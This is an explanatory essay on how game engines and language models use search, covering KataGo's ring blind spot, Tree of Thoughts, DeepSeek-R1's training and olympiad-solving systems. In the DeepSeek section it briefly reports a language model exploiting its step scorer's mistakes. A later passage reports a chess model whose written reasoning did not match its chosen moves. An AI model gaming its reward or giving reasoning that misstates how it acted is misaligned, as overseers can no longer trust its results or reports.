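In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a game in which Leela saved a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress. They gave a position from the game to an early Chessformer network with 243 million weights. Without search, the network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish rated its advantage at +7. For over 100 moves, its rating stayed above +3, a level that normally means a win more than 99%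 of the time.

Monroe and Chalmers chose this position because it shows their network at its best, so it is not evidence of how often the network recognises fortresses. A second example is more informative because it includes a control. The network gave its highest probability, 37%, to a pawn advance that trapped a white rook. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the probability fell to 4.76%. The network was responding to a pawn that mattered, whereas KataGo's evaluation changed when researchers broke an irrelevant ring.

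In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at DeepMind tried to improve AlphaZero's play in positions that people find much easier than chess engines do, such as the Penrose positions. They trained one network to play as a team of players with different styles. The team solved more puzzles than the ordinary version, including some of the Penrose positions, and was 50 Elo points stronger in general play, which corresponds to an expected score of 57%. In the best-known Penrose position, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a few pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

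### A missing concept or missing examples

The programs may fail in these ways because they lack a concept that a person would form. A beginner can learn why a ring is in danger from an explanation and perhaps a few games, and can then apply the idea to a ring of any size. KataGo needed new training for each variation. It trained on about 1.26 billion more positions between the start of Wu's repair and May 2024. If 0.08% of them came from the ring games, that is about a million examples, and Wu later increased the share.

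A position that Wang and colleagues built by hand also supports this reading. Black has several separate columns of stones, with two empty points between neighbouring columns, and can win by connecting them all. If White plays on one of the two points, Black takes the other. This rule guarantees a win, yet when KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. The individual replies need not have been difficult, because if Black had to reply correctly 20 times, an error rate of 2.5% per reply would lose about 40% of games. A person who knows why the rule works can apply it every time without having to evaluate each new position.

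On the other reading, the programs lack only suitable training or enough depth. Self-play rarely produces rings, so KataGo had few finished games from which to learn their value. Leela's self-play presumably produces fortresses, and the resulting draws could teach a network to recognise them. Each defender in the nine rounds also learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think a less compute-intensive way of finding attacks could supply enough variety for a full defence. If so, a better-trained network with the same search might be enough.

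People have blind spots too, as Zahavy and colleagues point out. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring. Pelrine learned the method from a program that had found it by trial and error. The contest is also uneven, because the adversary could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as its trainers liked. Nobody can do that to a human player, who would probably change tactics after losing a few games the same way.

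An experiment could separate these readings by using pairs of positions that differ in one stone, so that one has a complete ring and the other has a gap, but that have the same best move and number of moves to the capture. If depth were the whole problem, a program would do equally badly on both. One such pair already counts against that explanation. On an 11-by-11 board, the vision transformer with 512 simulations gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a ring position that Black should win. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. With 2,048 simulations, the figure for the complete ring fell to 6.5%, so more search could correct the error here, but it was needed only when the ring was complete.

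Researchers could test whether KataGo lacks a concept or only examples by training copies of it on more and more kinds of ring while leaving out some kinds, such as very long rings or two rings joined together. If the copies only lacked examples, their accuracy on the omitted kinds should rise steadily as the training became more varied. If they lacked the concept, they should do well on familiar rings but keep failing on the omitted kinds. The nine rounds of attack and defence look more like the second result, but each new adversary had searched for the ring the defender handled worst, so rings chosen at random from the omitted kinds would give a fairer measure. Beginners should take the same test after seeing a few examples without an explanation, because people may also need someone to explain the idea.

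## Reasoning where the moves, rules and outcomes are not given

AlphaZero and KataGo get a list of legal moves, an exact simulator and a final score from ordinary program code. Someone trying to prove a theorem has no list of possible next steps, and many everyday decisions have no simulator or final score either.

A language model might fill these gaps, since it can suggest a next step in almost any subject and assess progress so far. Since 2023, researchers have combined language models with tree search in this way, and their results help show which of AlphaZero's components a search can do without.

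### A tree of written thoughts

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied tree search to "thoughts" instead of chess moves. A thought is a short piece of text that takes the problem one step further, such as an equation, a word in a crossword or a plan for a story. They drew on Newell and Simon's view of problem solving as a search through a tree, and wanted to add a slow "System 2" to a language model's quick choice of each next word.

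Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the method works as follows:

1. The language model reads the numbers and proposes several equations. One of them is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model rates each proposal as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It does this three times for each proposal.
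3. The program keeps the five best proposals and drops the rest.
4. The model continues from each of those five. After 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, the game is solved.

Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---:|
| Answer at once | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
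| Tree, keeping one proposal per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five proposals per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. A chain that never goes back cannot recover from this. Repeating the chain is a poor remedy. If every chain had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 100 would be correct in 98% of games. The actual figure was 49%, so GPT-4 must have kept failing on the same games.

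The tree search needed many calls to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 280 per game, based on about 70 nodes with four calls each. The Game of 24 is an easy problem for ordinary search. There are 18 ways to choose which numbers to combine over the three steps and six possible results for each pair, which gives 18 × 6³ = 3,888 sequences. A simple program can try them all in a fraction of a second. Like chess, the game has a fixed list of moves, exact rules and a clear result, and in the experiment GPT-4 had to supply them from memory.

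Yao and colleagues also tested creative writing, where no rule settles the result. The model drafted five plans for a passage and voted on the best. GPT-4 then scored the passages for coherence, and the researchers compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. The tree method did better here too, but coherence is a modest standard for a piece of writing.

### What a search needs from its judge

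*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the method in terms of traditional search and identifies several features of such search that it lacks. A chess position has perhaps 35 legal moves. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^100 possible thoughts of 20 tokens. The model can propose only a handful, and it may propose different ones if asked again. When asked for a list of alternatives, it tends to offer variations on a single idea. Two lines of thought can also reach the same result in different words, and the program will then explore that result twice.

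The consequences of a step are also less reliable. In most of these methods, the new "position" is the old text with the new thought added. A chess program's code prevents a bishop from moving like a knight, but if the model writes 13 − 9 = 5, every continuation from that point starts from the wrong numbers. The search then depends on the model to detect the mistake when it evaluates the result.

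*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measures how good such a judge has to be. It compares three methods of using a language model to write database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. The simplest, re-ranking, generates several complete programs and picks the one the judge scores highest. Iterative correction revises a complete program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds the program a line or clause at a time, and judges each partial program by having the model finish it.

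The first experiment used an artificial judge that had access to the correct answer but gave the wrong verdict in a fixed share of cases. With a judge that was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it did better than both. One likely reason is that tree search relies on the judge repeatedly. If a program has five lines and the judge must choose the correct line each time, a judge with 80% accuracy gets all five right 33% of the time, compared with 59% at 90% accuracy and 95% at 99%.

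Real judges mostly fell short of the required accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database queries and 94% of the time on the mathematics. CodeLlama-13B, the model that wrote the programs, did so between 49% and 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With language models as judges, tree search brought negligible gains, and Chen and colleagues' version took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods. Language models have become better judges since then, so the required accuracy is a more lasting result than these scores. The requirement may still be too low, because the artificial judge made its mistakes at random, while a real judge may make the same mistake about a whole family of answers, as KataGo does with rings.

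Tree search sometimes failed even with a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues examined 25 database problems that iterative correction had solved and tree search had not. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen wrongly between partial programs with equal scores. Early in the search, every attempt had failed and every step scored zero, so the scores could not guide the search, just as when a program tries to cover the mutilated chessboard with dominoes.

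Much of the extra time turned out to be unnecessary. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) added a check before each branching point. In one version, a language model classifies the next step as routine or not, and the program takes routine steps without exploring alternatives. This cut the running time of three tree-search methods by 75–85% on two sets of mathematics problems, often with little or no loss of accuracy. With savings of that size, a search that takes 10 to 20 times as long as a simpler method would take only 1.5 to 5 times as long. In another version, the model proposes several next steps, and the program branches only if fewer than half of them agree. This version saved time less reliably, because a few problems produced extremely long steps.

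*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that tree search works best where the final answer can be reliably checked, such as by a numerical check in mathematics or a set of tests for a program. In those areas, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over a model's single most likely answer. The review also describes search programs in which each node is a complete solution and each move rewrites it. These programs have no fixed list of moves, but a programmer still decides what counts as a move.

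### Why DeepSeek's team abandoned tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero's whole training loop to teach a language model to reason, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the attempt as unsuccessful. The team had the model divide its answers into steps, searched among those steps with Monte Carlo tree search, and used the answers this search found to train both the model and a value model that judged partial answers.

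The team tried to keep improving the system through repeated rounds of search and training, but ran into two problems. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so the team limited how many the search could explore from each node, and the search then got stuck on answers that were only locally the best. The value model, which guided every step of the search, was also hard to train. Search could improve answers when it used a value model trained beforehand, but the team did not find that repeated rounds produced continued improvement. The team also had trouble with a model that scored individual reasoning steps, because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the language model learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

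The method that worked was simpler. For each question, the model wrote 16 complete answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program compared the final results with a known solution, or ran test cases if the answer was a computer program. Training then used the formula

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

where r is the reward for one answer, and the average and standard deviation cover the group of 16. If 4 of the 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more probable and that of the wrong ones less so. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. (The real reward also included a part for following the required format.)

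The first model trained in this way, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches, without being given examples of this.

| System | Proposes steps | Works out the result | Judges unfinished work | Checks the final answer |
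|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules | Program code | Trained network | The rules |
| Tree of Thoughts | Language model | Language model | Language model | No separate check |
| R1-Zero in training | Language model | Language model | No separate judge | Known answer or test cases |
| R1-Zero in use | Language model | Language model | No separate judge | No separate check |

R1-Zero thus did without most of AlphaZero's components, but its training still needed an external check on the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the method depends on reliable checking and does not carry over well to tasks such as long-form writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. The method also needed a strong model to start with. Two smaller models showed no meaningful improvement on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

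DeepSeek gives no scores for its tree-search experiments, so we cannot tell how close they came to working, and it says that their failure does not rule the method out. *DeepSearch* (2025) suggests that this caution was right. It built tree search into the same general kind of training, to help a model find solutions it would otherwise miss. The model, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 62.95% on a group of mathematics tests, a record for its size at the time, and its training took 5.7 times fewer hours of processor time. This is evidence that search can still help to train a small model when a program can check the answers, but it does not show whether search would help a model as large as DeepSeek's.

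### One long attempt or many short ones

A model that writes one long chain of reasoning can go back when it gets stuck, but the same amount of computation could instead produce several short attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two approaches on Sudoku and on CountDown, a game like the Game of 24 whose target need not be 24. They trained small language models from scratch, so they controlled all the training data.

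One model learned from complete records of depth-first search, including all the dead ends. This search follows one line until it fails, then backtracks to the last choice and tries another. The other model learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts at test time. It got credit if any attempt was correct, which is reasonable for puzzles whose answers are easy to check. With the same amount of computation, the independent attempts did better on CountDown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

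Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of steps. CountDown with four numbers takes three steps. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, one attempt in eight succeeds, and ten attempts have a 74% chance of producing a solution. The Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty squares. Even with a 90% chance of filling each square correctly, only about one independent attempt in 560 would solve the whole puzzle. A solver that can go back to the mistake does not have to start again.

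The backtracking model also had the weaknesses of the search it was trained on. The depth-first search had solved only 57% of the CountDown games, and making the model larger did not help. The model wrote out steps it could have done internally, and when the researchers removed one intermediate step from the training records, it did about as well as the model that made independent attempts.

They then trained both CountDown models further with DeepSeek's method. The backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the games, compared with 57% for its teacher, and searched differently. The other model solved a little over 40% at its first attempt, mostly games it could already solve within 64 attempts, but its answers became so alike that extra attempts no longer helped much. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network without search, it similarly learned mainly to promote moves it had already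 ranked highly, whereas the backtracking model in CountDown could discover more.

### Is a chain of thought a learned search?

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can learn to search. A written solution usually leaves out how someone found it. A proof may begin "let n be the smallest counterexample" without mentioning the starting points that failed, so training on finished proofs exposes a model to little of the search behind them. The paper proposes training models on that hidden process, which it calls Meta Chain-of-Thought. The model first learns from search records written out in order, like those Qin and colleagues used, and then improves through reinforcement learning. The paper also reports that leading models already behave in ways consistent with a search carried out within the text.

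If this is right, reasoning models still do tree search, but training has moved it into the text, where the model's output determines when to branch and when to go back. This would support both the view that deliberation is search and the view that a network can learn to search without a separate program.

A chain of thought can also do things that AlphaZero's tree cannot. It can record a general finding, such as the fact that every domino covers one square of each colour, and use it much later. It can also change the description of the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* prints part of an answer in which the model had to solve

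√(a − √(a + x)) = x

for x. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, a fourth-degree equation that is awkward to solve. It then announces an "aha moment" and goes back over its steps. A mathematician might notice at this point that the same equation is only quadratic in a. If we treat x as known and a as unknown, it gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x, and the rest is easy. The printed part of the answer shows the model going back, which is search-like behaviour, but stops before showing whether it found this better description.

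A supporter of the search view can call "solve for a instead" one more move, as Kaplan and Simon might have done. But nobody had to list this move in advance, as they did for AlphaZero, because the model can write down any idea it can express. Whether it uses this freedom well is an empirical question.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found similar behaviour in models that reason by repeatedly updating their internal state instead of writing their thoughts down. It tracked which multiple-choice answer each model favoured at every step. In 32% of cases, a model held one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in wording to the question, compared with 25% by chance. This suggests that the models often moved away from a superficial match. The paper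 claims that revising answers made the models more accurate, based on accuracy being 34% higher in cases with a switch. But those cases may have involved different questions, and only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer.

Written reasoning can also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a model to name the best move in a chess position immediately, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason before moving. It played well, but its reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose, so text that looks like a search may not be the process that selected the move. A second model first learned to predict a line of four to six moves and its outcome. After reinforcement learning, it played about as well as the first, and its reasoning matched its moves.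 The same kind of reinforcement learning can therefore produce reasoning that is consistent or inconsistent with the chosen move, depending on what the model learned before.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, conclude more generally that producing long text is not enough for controlled problem solving. The system must also check intermediate claims, consider alternatives and return to an earlier point when something has gone wrong. They point out that taking more samples does not correct an error that all the samples share, just as averaging did not correct shared errors in KataGo's search.

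### The mathematical olympiad with and without a formal checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison between formal search and reasoning in ordinary language. School students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which attempted the 2024 problems, is the most similar of these systems to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean works out what remains to be proved after each step and confirms when the proof is complete, so AlphaProof has an exact simulator and a reliable final result. It has no short list of legal moves, so a trained network has to propose the steps that the search tries. People had to translate the problems into Lean before it could start.

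AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported results for a language model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

| System | Year | Score out of 42 | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28, one point below gold | Up to three days for some problems | Two mathematicians with long olympiad experience |
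| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35, gold | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | The olympiad's official coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35, gold | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |

The later systems scored higher in less time without a formal checker. This is strong evidence that solving hard mathematical problems does not require an exact simulator. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing search, because the problems, the underlying models and probably the amount of computation all differed. Gemini Deep Think also explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them, which is a kind of search that does not need Lean.

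The formal method has advantages that the scores do not measure. If Lean accepts a proof, the only remaining doubt is whether someone translated the problem correctly, whereas experts have to check a proof written in ordinary language. On its hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations, practised on them and changed its weights before returning to the original. Byrnes thought that a general intelligence would need to change its weights while it worked. AlphaProof did so, but it relied on Lean to check its practice proofs.

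### Chess in words

A language model playing chess from a description of the board has to keep track of the pieces and apply the rules itself, while AlphaZero is given everything it needs. This may explain an apparent counterexample from Dionisopoulos and colleagues, who contrast the gold medals in mathematics with the poor chess of the same kind of model. In a 2025 exhibition tournament, leading reasoning models still made simple blunders and illegal moves.

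In April 2026, the researchers knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. They considered OpenAI's o3, which won the 2025 tournament, the best reasoning model at chess. The field moves fast, so newer models may play better. The researchers also cite an estimated rating of about 1700, the strength of a good club player, for an older OpenAI model that named a move without any reasoning. Stockfish stood at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on a rating list for computer programs, although ratings from different lists are not directly comparable.

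One possible remedy is to teach a language model to search. Dionisopoulos and colleagues generated training texts that described an alpha-beta search in ordinary sentences, including the lines examined, the values found and the reasons for discarding moves. Adding these texts made the model worse. The researchers think the useful information, the moves and their values, was buried among stock phrases that the model could memorise. The model learned more from short answers containing only a best move or a best line. A small share of the search texts was still useful as part of a varied mixture. The best resulting model, with 7 billion weights, beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion, on several chess tests.

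A DeepMind team had more success with a model designed for board games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves, the resulting positions and the value of each move. In the external version, an ordinary tree search took all of this information from the model, without using a chess program. In the internal version, the model wrote out a search tree itself before choosing a move. Both versions played better than the same model without search, and the team reached grandmaster strength while examining far fewer positions than a traditional engine does.

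This shows that search can work without an exact simulator if a network has learned the rules thoroughly, and that a model can carry out a useful search in its own text. But the model wrote moves and values in a compact notation instead of words, after a great deal of training on games. Its success is therefore compatible with the claim that no language model had reached competition level by discussing positions in words.

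The difference between chess and mathematics is less surprising given what each demands. A chess player often has to calculate many short lines exactly, where one oversight can lose the game, and a tree search does this with little computation. Solving an olympiad problem usually requires finding a suitable idea and following it through a fairly short argument. There are too many possible ideas to list, but a language model has been trained on enough mathematics to suggest good ones.

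### When nobody explains the rules

In chess and mathematics, the solver knows the rules. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players have to discover the rules. A player begins with a few elements, such as water and earth, and combines them to make new ones without being told which combinations work.

A program could try every pair. With 100 elements, there are 5,050 pairs, counting an element combined with itself, and each success creates new pairs to try. People can do better because they know enough about the world to guess that water and earth will make mud. They also have to consider what a discovery might lead to. An element that combines with many others is more useful than one that combines with none, even if the player cannot use it yet.

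Most language models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did not. DeepSeek's R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1. R1 wasted fewer turns on combinations it already knew than models without a long chain of thought did. But it tried more new combinations that failed than people and o1 did, and no more that succeeded, so its weakness was in choosing what to try next.

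AlphaZero's visit counts would not correct this, because its first choice among untried moves depends on a prior it learned from millions of games with the same rules. A player facing a new game has to form a prior from what they know about other things and revise it after a few attempts.
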